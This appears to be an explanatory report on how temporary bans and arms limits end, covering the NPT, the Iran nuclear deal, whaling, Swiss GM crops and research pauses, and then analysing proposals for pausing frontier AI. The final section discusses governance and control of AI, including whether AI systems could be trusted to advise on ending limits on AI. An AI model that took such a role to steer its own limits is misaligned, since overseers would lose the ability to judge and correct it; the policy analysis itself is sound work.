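Dhanapala writes that the extension was legally binding but the other two decisions were only politically binding. The countries without nuclear weapons had therefore exchanged a legal right to reconsider the treaty for promises they could not enforce.

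China tested a nuclear weapon four days later, and France resumed testing that September. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it is still not in force. By 2020, talks on weapons material had not started, and the Middle East had no weapons-free zone.

### Did they give up their leverage?

Malaysia had warned that indefinite extension would give the nuclear powers a "carte blanche". Rauf writes that many supporters of the extension, including Dhanapala, now accept that the warnings about broken promises and lost leverage were right.

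The concessions before the conference suggest that the deadline gave these countries some influence. But most of them also depended on the treaty to stop their neighbours from building nuclear weapons. The Acronym Institute observed that they wanted the power to bring the treaty down but also feared it, which would have made it hard to threaten to do so more than once.

The nuclear powers kept disarming after the pressure of the deadline was gone. Malaysia put the world's nuclear arsenals at about 41,000 warheads in 1995, and Rauf's figure for 2020 is about 14,500. But most of that reduction came from American and Russian decisions, and it is weak evidence of whether a second deadline would have produced more.

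Du Preez defends the 1995 decision differently. He thinks that with 25-year periods, members might have found it impossible to agree on another extension at the 2022 review conference, where Russia blocked consensus after invading Ukraine. That danger seems exaggerated, because members seek consensus at review conferences, but Article X let a majority decide on extension. Under the green-light version, which Indonesia and its allies formally proposed, the treaty would have continued even if the members had agreed on nothing.

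Permanence has still protected the treaty from its members' disputes. In May 2026 the third review conference in a row ended without an agreed document, but the treaty stayed in force. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war in Iran and the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president called the result "disastrous for this regime".

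### Iran's six-month plan lasted two years

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising that share. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb normally needs about 90%. Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% comes early, so a country with uranium enriched to 20% or 60% is much closer to a bomb than it might seem.

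On 24 November 2013 Iran agreed to an interim plan with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5%, dilute or convert its 20%-enriched uranium, and install no more centrifuges. In return it would receive limited relief from sanctions, including access to $4.2 billion of its frozen oil revenue. The plan took effect in January 2014 for a six-month term, which the parties could renew by mutual consent.

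The negotiators extended the interim deal in July 2014 until November, and then until the end of June 2015. After several more extensions of a few days each, they reached the full deal on 14 July. The interim limits remained until the full deal took effect on 16 January 2016, almost exactly two years after they started.

The extensions were possible partly because both sides benefited from them. Iran's most worrying nuclear work stayed on hold, and Iran received about $700 million of its frozen money for each extra month. Neither side would have gained by letting the plan lapse while a better agreement still seemed likely.

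The negotiators had also agreed in the interim plan that the full deal would be temporary. Its limits would have a "specified long-term duration", after which other countries would treat Iran like any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. They still had to negotiate the number of years.

### Different limits had different end dates

The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, and the UN Security Council resolution that endorsed it contained these main restrictions:

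| Restriction | Length | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| UN limits on Iran's trade in major weapons | 5 years | October 2020, or earlier |
| UN limits on Iran's ballistic missile activities | 8 years | October 2023, or earlier |
| Power to restore the old UN sanctions | 10 years | October 2025 |
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years | January 2031 |
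| At most 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment at the underground Fordow site | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of key centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

The weapons and missile limits would end on their fixed dates or when the IAEA reached a "broader conclusion", whichever came first. A broader conclusion is a finding that all the nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use, which requires inspectors to look for secret activities as well as check the declared ones. The same rule applied to the October 2023 deadline for the United States to seek an end to its sanctions laws and for Iran to seek ratification of stronger inspections.

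A good finding by inspectors could therefore bring sanctions relief forward, but a bad one could not postpone it. This gave Iran a reason to cooperate with inspectors and guaranteed that the restrictions would end. Under a "whichever comes last" rule, the limits would have lasted until the inspectors were satisfied, but Iran would have risked living with them indefinitely and probably would not have signed. Negotiators would face the same choice if they combined an end date with a capability threshold in an AI agreement.

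The IAEA never reached the broader conclusion for Iran, so only the dates mattered. The limits on enrichment were tied only to dates, not to that conclusion.

The Iran deal's snapback provision allowed UN sanctions to return without the usual Security Council vote to impose them. If a participant in the deal complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

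### Did the sunsets only delay an Iranian bomb?

Critics argued that Iran could get a nuclear weapons capability by waiting. It would keep much of its nuclear industry, develop better centrifuges, recover economically, and then expand enrichment legally. President Barack Obama partly conceded this in an April 2015 radio interview. He said that after about 13 years Iran might need almost no time to produce enough material for a bomb.

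Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress in March 2015 that the restrictions should stay until Iran stopped attacking its neighbours, supporting terrorism and threatening Israel. He wanted the limits to depend on Iran's behaviour instead of a date. His conditions would have been very hard to verify and covered much more than Iran's nuclear programme.

The deal's defenders answered that the delay was valuable in itself. American officials estimated that before the deal Iran could have produced enough material for one bomb in two or three months, and that during the deal's first decade it would need at least a year. That would give other governments time to respond if Iran broke the limits. Iran would also have to get rid of about 98% of its enriched uranium.

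Defenders of the Iran deal also pointed out that some obligations had no end date. Iran remained bound by the NPT and promised never to seek nuclear weapons, and the stronger inspections were meant to become permanent once Iran ratified them. They argued that a future president would still have every option that was available in 2015, including military force, and would know much more about Iran's programme.

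The critics were right that the most important limits would end before anyone could be sure Iran's aims had changed. But this was a stronger argument against relying on the deal as a permanent solution than against having a deal at all. To prove the deal was worse than no deal, they needed to show that sanctions or force would have produced longer limits, or that sanctions relief would have helped Iran more than 15 years of restrictions would have held it back.

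### The deal collapsed before its first sunset

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He called the deal's sunset provisions unacceptable, among other complaints.

Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them in stages. In January 2020, nine months before the first date in the table, it said it would no longer observe any limit on its enrichment work. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. The IAEA estimated that by mid-June 2025 Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which by the agency's measure would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

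This shows how quickly Iran could rebuild, which supports the critics' concern about the industry it had kept, but it doesn't show what Iran would have done when the limits expired. Under the original deal, Iran would still be limited to 300 kg of uranium enriched up to 3.67% in December 2026, with four years left.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). It also ended inspections at the bombed sites, so the IAEA could no longer account for the uranium.

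A sunset then contributed directly to the next crisis. On 18 October 2025, Britain, France and Germany would lose the power to trigger snapback, the return of UN sanctions on Iran. They offered to postpone that deadline by up to six months if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran's response did not satisfy them, so they triggered snapback on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. Without the October deadline, the Europeans could have kept the threat of snapback in reserve for longer.

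### Still negotiating over the number of years

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. After a ceasefire in April, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final deal. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Even after two wars, the negotiators were still discussing a temporary limit. A framework they considered before the memorandum would have halted enrichment for 15 to 20 years, according to the Latin Times' *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (2026).

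The 60 days ended on 17 August without a deal. In November Trump said the United States did not need one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 5 December that talks were still possible if the United States was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

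The IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the Israeli attacks began.

### Why one limit became permanent and the other collapsed

In 1995 most NPT members wanted the treaty to continue, and a majority could extend it for all of them. The treaty mainly required them to continue going without nuclear weapons, which few of them were trying to build. The Iran deal's limits applied only to Iran, which had accepted them because they would end. Extending them would have required Iran's consent, and Iran had little reason to give it without further concessions.

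The two agreements also differed in how much damage one departure could do. The NPT survived North Korea's 2003 announcement that it was leaving, because nearly every other country still benefited from membership. The Iran deal depended on exchanging nuclear limits for sanctions relief, and the United States controlled the most important sanctions. The deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never ratified, so a new president could abandon it without giving notice.

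The NPT's 25-year clause resembles one of the options Finke considers for AI, a fixed term followed by a vote on extension. In 1995 that procedure worked among countries that mostly wanted to keep the limit, but a majority vote cannot force a determined government to comply. Iran is still a member of the NPT, and its foreign ministry said in November that it would honour its obligations while it remained a member, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, which the Arms Control Association considers a violation of the safeguards agreement the treaty requires.

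## Do temporary bans on technologies and practices get lifted?

Arms limits bind governments that watch each other closely, while bans on commercial activities or research mostly bind companies, farmers and scientists. The people who want to keep these bans often take no part in the banned activity. Governments or scientists announced all seven bans below as temporary.

| Ban | Stated length | Default at expiry | Who had to agree | Who gained from keeping it | Result by December 2026 |
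|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling (agreed 1982) | No end date, review by 1990 | Continues | Three-quarters of voting members, to lift it | Conservation groups, whale-watching firms | Still in force, but some countries hunt outside it |
| Genetically modified crops in Switzerland (2005) | 5 years | Lapses | Both houses of parliament, to renew it | Farmers who sell GM-free food | Parliament has extended it five times, now to 2030 |
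| Customs duties on electronic transmissions (1998) | Usually about 2 years at a time | Lapses | Every member of the World Trade Organization, to renew it | Exporters of software, films and other digital products | Lapsed in March 2026 |
| Older German reactors (March 2011) | 3 months | Lapses | Federal and state governments, to prolong it | Opponents of nuclear power, renewable energy firms | A permanent law replaced it, and the last reactors closed in 2023 |
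| Some recombinant DNA experiments (1974) | Until scientists had assessed the risks | Continues, but voluntary | Nobody formally | People worried about laboratory accidents | Scientists ended most of it in 1975 |
| US funding of certain virus research (2014) | Until the government had a new policy | Continues | The White House and health agencies, to lift it | People worried about laboratory accidents | Lifted in 2017, but a 2025 order paused similar funding |
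| US offshore oil leasing (1981) | 1 year at a time | Lapses | Congress and the president, to renew it | Coastal tourism, fishing and property owners | Lapsed in 2008 |

The whaling and Swiss bans are still in force, and Germany made its ban permanent. The other four ended, but the banned activity resumed promptly only after the two research pauses. American oil companies did not start drilling off the Atlantic coast in 2008, and governments have not rushed to tax downloads in 2026.

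Whether a ban lapses or continues by default doesn't explain these results by itself. Three of the bans had no end date, and two of those ended within about three years. Congress renewed the offshore ban for 27 years even though it would have lapsed every autumn without a new vote. The default seems to matter most when many parties each have a veto.

### Defaults and vetoes

Suppose five parties review a ban, and each favours continuing it with probability one half, independently of the others.

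- If renewal needs all five, the ban survives with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.
- If lifting the ban needs all five, it ends only when all five want to end it. That also has a probability of 1/32, so the ban survives with probability 31/32, or about 97%.

The parties have the same opinions in both cases. If a simple majority decided, the chance of survival would be 50% under either default.

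The gap grows if the parties meet repeatedly and decide afresh each time. A ban has about a 73% chance of surviving ten reviews if all five parties must agree to lift it, but would almost certainly be gone after two if all five must agree to renew it.

Real parties don't decide independently, because they respond to the same events, pressure each other and trade favours. If all five always voted the same way, both bans would have a 50% chance of surviving.

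The World Trade Organization has 166 members and renewed its ban on digital customs duties by consensus. If each member had independently been 99% likely to agree, a renewal would have had only a 19% chance of passing. Yet the members kept renewing the ban for most of 28 years.

Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, explains that the WTO's ban on digital tariffs cost governments little in 1998, when companies traded few products digitally. The ban lapsed after the failed conferences of 1999 and 2003, but only because members disagreed on other subjects, and they restored it both times. As digital trade grew, some developing countries began to worry about lost tariff revenue. They also found that threatening to block renewal gave them leverage in other negotiations. India, Indonesia, South Africa and others made that threat in 2022, and members agreed to renew the ban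 only in the last days of that year's conference.

At the next deadline, in March 2026, both sides wanted to extend the ban but disagreed on how long. The United States wanted nearly five years, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two. According to *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) from USTR, the US trade negotiator's office, 164 members had agreed to an extension until the end of 2030. That was not enough, and the ban lapsed. The conference chair said "we ran out of time", according to Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026).

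Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. The ban was still lapsed in October, when the WTO's General Council met and again made no decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Agreements among smaller groups have partly replaced the ban. Twenty-three members promised not to charge one another these duties from 8 May, and 67 members plan to apply an agreement among themselves that includes a permanent version of the promise. Those 67 may therefore end up with a stronger commitment than the one that lapsed. The lapse has had little practical effect so far, partly because nobody has found an easy way to charge customs duty on a download. Jose thinks this difficulty did more than the ban to keep governments from trying.

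### Would the whaling ban have survived the opposite default?

The whaling ban has the opposite default, since it stays in force unless members vote to change it. Members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set catch limits in a document called the Schedule, and changing it takes a three-quarters majority, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. In 1982 they voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter", according to the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*. They promised to review the decision by 1990, but the zero limits would stay unless a three-quarters majority voted to change them.

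Three later votes give a rough idea of how much this default mattered:

| | For ending or loosening the ban | For keeping it | Share for keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 23 | 29 | 56% |
| 2018 | 27 | 41 | 60% |
| 2024 | 12 | 37 | 76% |

The 2005 and 2018 votes were on Japanese proposals, which failed to win a majority, let alone the three-quarters they needed. But if the ban had needed three-quarters to *continue*, it would have lapsed both times. The 2024 vote was on a resolution supporting the ban, and the figures come from the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. Supporters would just have reached three-quarters that year, partly because Japan had left the commission in 2019 and could no longer vote.

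Some governments might have voted differently if the ban had been about to expire, so the comparison is only approximate. It is still better evidence than the five-party example, because it involves real governments voting under an actual rule.

In 2026 Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that could have led to renewed commercial hunting. Grenada withdrew it without a vote on the last day of the meeting in Hobart, Australia (Alberts 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

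The whaling ban has lasted partly because the countries that most disliked it could get around it. Norway objected in 1982, so the ban never bound it. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, and Japan hunted for what it called scientific research before it left. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group, calculated that the three countries had killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986. Without these ways around the ban, whaling countries would have had a much stronger reason to fight it or break up the commission.

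### Meeting the original conditions did not end the bans

The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two reasons for the 1982 decision to pause commercial whaling. Scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers to agree on safe catches, a problem that research could settle. Governments also had a disagreement that research could not settle, about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

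The commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a new method for setting safe catches, and the commission accepted it. Some governments then wanted to reopen hunting of certain groups of minke whales, a small and fairly numerous species. But the commission had also decided that no hunting could start until it had a system of inspectors and observers.

A working group began designing the system in 1994. Over the next decade governments argued about observers on ships, satellite tracking, DNA records of every whale killed, how to divide the costs, animal welfare and rules for scientific whaling. In 2004 the commission's chair proposed a compromise that would have allowed commercial whaling but restricted it to national waters for an initial period, such as five years. Some governments thought the safeguards were too weak, and others objected to tying the end of the ban to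 an agreement on inspections. The working group reported an impasse in 2006, and the commission planned no further talks.

Whaling countries could reasonably complain that the requirements kept growing, but inspections were a sensible requirement. In earlier decades the Soviet Union had secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than it reported, so a safe catch limit would have meant little if nobody could check whether countries obeyed it. The trouble was that governments opposed to all whaling also helped decide when the checks were good enough.

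Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified (GM) crops in November 2005, against their government's advice. Three years later, the government wanted to extend the ban to allow time for research, as the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* explains. The Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology pointed out that, unless parliament acted, farmers could grow GM crops commercially once the ban ended.

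The research programme included 30 projects and cost about 12 million Swiss francs. Its scientists found no identifiable harm to the environment, according to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk, say scientists*. They also found that the crops then available offered Swiss farmers little benefit. TagesWoche's *Scientists' findings don't satisfy politicians* reported that the results did not persuade politicians, farmers or environmentalists that the plants were safe. Parliament extended the ban to 2017, then 2021, then 2025.

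By 2025 the reason for the ban had changed. The government wanted time to write a separate law for newer techniques, which can edit a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. A parliamentary committee had proposed extending the ban by two years, but the government asked for five. The lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42 (Bluewin, *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*, 2025), and nobody in the upper house voted against it (Wild beim Wild, *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*). Switzerland has still not authorised any GM plant for cultivation (naturalsciences.ch, *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*).

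The Swiss had good evidence that GM crops posed little risk, but also that they offered little benefit, so there seemed to be little to lose by delaying a few more years. The ban was also narrow. It has never applied to field trials or to the sale of GM food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. A ban on something more valuable would probably have met more resistance.

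### Who forms an interest in a ban?

A ban can create its own supporters. Businesses adapt to it and come to depend on it, while the businesses that would have gained from lifting it shrink or never start.

Whaling is probably the clearest case. While the ban was in force, whale-watching grew into a large industry that needs live whales near the coast. *The evolution of the International Whaling Commission* (Parsons, 2026) argues that subjects such as whale-watching and pollution now matter at least as much to the commission's members as catch limits. The commission was set up in 1946 largely to manage hunting, but its staff, scientists and member governments now have plenty to do even if commercial hunting never returns.

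The ban also has supporters in countries that vote against it. Before the 2026 meeting, 11 local environmental groups asked Antigua's government to withdraw its resolution, and about two-thirds of respondents to a June survey opposed commercial whaling. Gilkes, who campaigns with the groups, argues in *Whose Whales?* (2026) that the country's position could put off tourists. The government did not change its mind, perhaps partly because of its long diplomatic relationship with Japan.

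In Switzerland, food without GM ingredients became a selling point. The Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei (2025), an alliance of groups opposed to GM farming, said the government's plan for gene-edited plants put this advantage at risk. Swissinfo's *Farmers say Switzerland isn’t ready for GM plants* reported that the Swiss Farmers' Association was not against GM plants in principle, but wanted the ban extended to 2017 even after the reassuring research.

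Some of these interests predated the bans. Swiss farmers and environmentalists had campaigned for the 2005 vote, and Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement decades before Fukushima. In such cases, the ban may have both passed and lasted because many people disliked the activity from the start.

Strong supporters aren't always enough to keep a ban either. American business wanted to keep the WTO ban and make it permanent, and Icso (2026), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, describes how the chamber lobbied for this at the March conference. Most of the world's governments agreed with the chamber, but two objections were enough to block them. Supporters of the whaling ban can keep it in place with a little over a quarter of the votes.

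The offshore oil ban was easier to renew. In 1981 Congress used a spending bill to stop the Interior Department from leasing some areas off California, and over the next decade it extended the ban to most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. The ban had to be renewed every year, but it was one paragraph in a bill that Congress needed to pass to fund the department. Coastal politicians from both parties protected it, and an opponent would have had to hold up the whole bill to remove it.

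That changed in summer 2008, when petrol passed $4 a gallon. President George W. Bush lifted a separate presidential ban in July and threatened to veto a bill that kept the congressional ban. The ban's supporters gave up, and it expired on 30 September.

### Lost skills and cancelled investment

Lifting a ban doesn't bring back the people and equipment that the activity needs. The longer a ban lasts, the more of them disappear, and the less there is to gain by lifting it.

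Critics of an AI pause have used Germany as a warning. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a recent law that let reactors run longer. The next day the government announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months, and they never restarted. Before the three months had passed, the government decided to close them for good, along with an eighth that was already out of service. On 30 June, parliament voted to close the other nine by the end of 2022.

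The accident mostly returned Germany to a plan that it had just abandoned. An earlier government had passed a law in 2002 that would have closed all the reactors by about the same date. Merkel's coalition had weakened that law only in autumn 2010, and the decision was unpopular. Two weeks after the three-month halt began, the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead a state government for the first time.

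The difficulty of restarting mattered in 2022, when Russia cut gas supplies and gave Germany a strong reason to keep its last three working reactors. But their owners had planned for years to close them that December. They had not ordered new fuel, which takes a year or more to make, and they had let staff contracts run down and skipped a major safety review. The government kept the reactors open only three and a half months longer, until 15 April 2023. Their owners are now dismantling them, so a future government that wanted nuclear power would probably have to build new plants.

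Before the 2005 vote, the Swiss Federal Council had warned parliament that uncertain prospects could make researchers leave the country and take their knowledge with them. Field trials remained legal during the ban, and Dirk Dobbelaere, who led the steering committee of the Swiss research programme, wanted them to continue partly to keep up the country's expertise, according to TagesWoche. An exception also helped preserve Japan's whaling fleet, which kept hunting throughout the whaling ban. In 2024, a Japanese company put a new factory ship into service.

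Other obstacles may also remain after a legal ban ends. When the offshore ban lapsed in 2008, the government still had to include the areas in a five-year leasing plan, consult the coastal states and find companies willing to bid. It planned a sale off Virginia but cancelled it after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. By the end of 2025 it had proposed new sales off California but had not held an oil lease sale off either coast since the ban lapsed. The political scientist Thomas Bernauer pointed out that if Switzerland refused farm subsidies for GM crops, the result would be the same as extending its ban.

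### When scientists wanted their field back

The two research pauses ended much sooner. In both cases, the researchers who had to pause were also the main experts on the risks of the work, and governments relied on them to write the rules for resuming it.

In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists, headed by Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. One kind could make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter set no end date but called for an international meeting early the next year.

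About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions matched to the risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice, riskier ones needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous would still have to wait. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It loosened the rules over the following years as the experiments caused no known harm.

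Three things made this pause easy to end. The scientists had set themselves a question they could answer in a few months, they had arranged the meeting in advance, and they were eager to resume work because the method was new and obviously valuable. Genentech, the first company built on it, was founded in 1976.

People outside the field were slower to allow the research. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own three-month halt on the riskier experiments. It extended the halt once while a panel of residents studied the question, then ended it in February 1977 after adding a few safety rules. The panel had no stake in the research and still let it go ahead, which suggests that scientists' self-interest was not the only reason the pauses ended.

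On 17 October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Researchers call this gain-of-function work. The pause affected 21 projects at first, but NIH soon let about half of them continue. Supporters of the research argued that some of it was needed to prepare for natural outbreaks.

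An advisory board of scientists and other experts studied the risks, and in December 2017 NIH lifted the pause. From then on, a government panel would review the most dangerous proposals before NIH funded them. Critics objected that few projects reached the panel because NIH, which funded the research, also decided which projects to send.

In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments on more transmissible bird flu. The halt lasted a year while governments worked out new rules, and then the researchers lifted it.

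Research also resumed so quickly that some of the disagreement over it was left unsettled. After the COVID-19 pandemic, many politicians came to see gain-of-function research as reckless, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind. Lifting a ban before critics of the banned work are satisfied may make it easier for them to restore the ban after the next accident or scare.

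### How often do legislatures renew temporary laws?

These seven well-known cases can't show how often temporary bans survive. People remember the whaling ban because it has lasted 40 years and the German halt because it ended an industry, but short bans that expired quietly are easy to forget. Even if the seven were a random sample, the fact that three survived would be consistent with a true survival rate anywhere from about 10% to 82%.

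American state governments provide a larger sample. In 1976 Colorado passed a law closing certain state agencies on set dates unless the legislature voted to keep them, and 35 other states passed similar laws within about five years. The campaign group Common Cause, which had promoted the idea, surveyed the results in 1982. By then the states had reviewed about 1,500 agencies, and legislatures had closed nearly one in five, changed about a third, and kept the rest much as they were.

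About four in five agencies survived, although the default was closure. This probably overstates how long a ban would last, because an agency has employees and clients who will lobby for it. Many of these agencies were boards that license barbers, plumbers and other trades, and people in those trades often like having fewer competitors. Many of the agencies that closed were small or barely active. The reviews took so much time that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990.

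An expiry date doesn't always end a policy, either. Congress approves many federal programmes for a limited number of years, but it can keep funding them afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office found that Congress had provided about $516 billion for 2024 to programmes whose approval had run out.

There seems to be no comparable count for temporary bans, and individual American laws have had different outcomes. In 1998, Congress barred states for three years from introducing new taxes on internet access. It repeatedly extended the ban, sometimes after a brief lapse, and made it permanent in 2016 as part of a larger trade bill.

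The United States' ten-year ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" expired in September 2004, although a majority of senators had voted that March to renew it. The 52 to 47 vote added the renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby then turned against the whole bill, and the Senate rejected it by 90 votes to 8.

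## How do proposals for an AI pause say it should end?

Most proposals for an AI pause are much more precise about what developers would have to stop doing than about when they could start again. Most also have no question that could be answered in months and no meeting at which to answer it, whereas the biologists who paused DNA research in 1974 had both.

### From six months to decades

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments would impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. The letter didn't explain what should happen if the rules weren't ready after six months, and the question never arose because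 no leading company stopped.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. The statement set no time limit and did not say who would judge whether these conditions were met.

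The whaling ban involved a similar pair of problems, one scientific and one of public opinion, and it continued after the scientific one was resolved. Scientists might likewise reach agreement on superintelligence without convincing the public, and the ban on it would then continue.

A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of demand into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. Their treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

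DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit would allow. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also ban some research into better algorithms, which a compute cap alone would not stop.

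Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. According to Finke, their conditions for ending it include:

- a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend) actually work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a global AI project that proceeds cautiously under international monitoring.

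The first two are at least meant to measure safety. Governments would have to choose to create the global project, and Finke points out that a country whose membership was required could keep the treaty in force by refusing to join.

The treaty's thresholds could change after it took effect, so the halt could loosen gradually. The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the treaty, and if both had to approve a change, either could block it.

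### Plan A and Plan S

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed story about how a slowdown could go well. It was written by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group known for an earlier scenario about an uncontrolled AI race. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can't stop superintelligence from arriving but can delay it until the world is ready.

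The group calls its recommendation Plan A. It has two separate halts:

- In 2029 the United States and China make a deal. They declare where their AI chips are, and all new training stops while they negotiate rules.
- In the early 2030s training resumes under a ceiling on AI capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
- In the mid-2030s they stop again, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people. They use these systems to work on alignment.
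- Around 2040 development restarts, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Without the deal it would have arrived in 2030.

The first halt works like an interim agreement, since it lasts until the negotiators finish the rules. The second lasts until people are very sure that the AI systems are aligned, and 2040 is only a guess at when that will be. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggests that by 2040 governments could trust these systems enough to let them guard the nuclear arsenals. He adds that if the systems then said that making superintelligence safe would take until 2100, people should wait.

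This would leave AI systems to advise on when the limits on AI should end. Governments would have to judge correctly whether those systems were trustworthy, because a mistake about that would probably lead to a bad decision about when to end the limits.

Alexander gives several reasons not to let a pause last too long. The deal might collapse. Even if inspectors found 98.5% of the world's chips, a secret project could use the rest to build dangerous AI, though the group estimates this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving, until someone could train a dangerous model on equipment small enough to hide. Meanwhile, the world would face pandemics and the risk of nuclear war without help from more advanced AI.

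As evidence that deals fall apart, Alexander cites START and New START, which lasted a few decades, and the Iran deal, which "barely made it two years". These examples are a little pessimistic, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years and the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. But most members of that treaty never wanted nuclear weapons, and the United States had already learned most of what it needed from testing. Governments would probably want advanced AI much more, so Alexander may be right to expect an AI deal to be less durable.

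Plan S is the longer halt that the group compares with Plan A. Governments would stop making frontier models more capable and take at least several years to agree on a safe way forward before resuming. The authors fear that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. They would prefer Plan S to Plan A if they thought the deal would be stable and that training better models early on would do little for safety. In an online discussion after the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, one of them wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

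Plan A also includes a safeguard in case the deal collapses early. China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips to stop the other from taking them. The researcher Tom Davidson has questioned whether this would work.

### Slowing companies down

A government could also act before any international deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August, propose four ways to slow American companies:

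1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on inference, which means running finished models for customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company has to publish. That would leave 5% for everything else. The government would adjust the shares as it measured how capable the models were.
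3. A delay before companies can use a new model to automate their own AI research, perhaps nine months after its training ends.
4. A maximum level of risk, judged by independent assessors.

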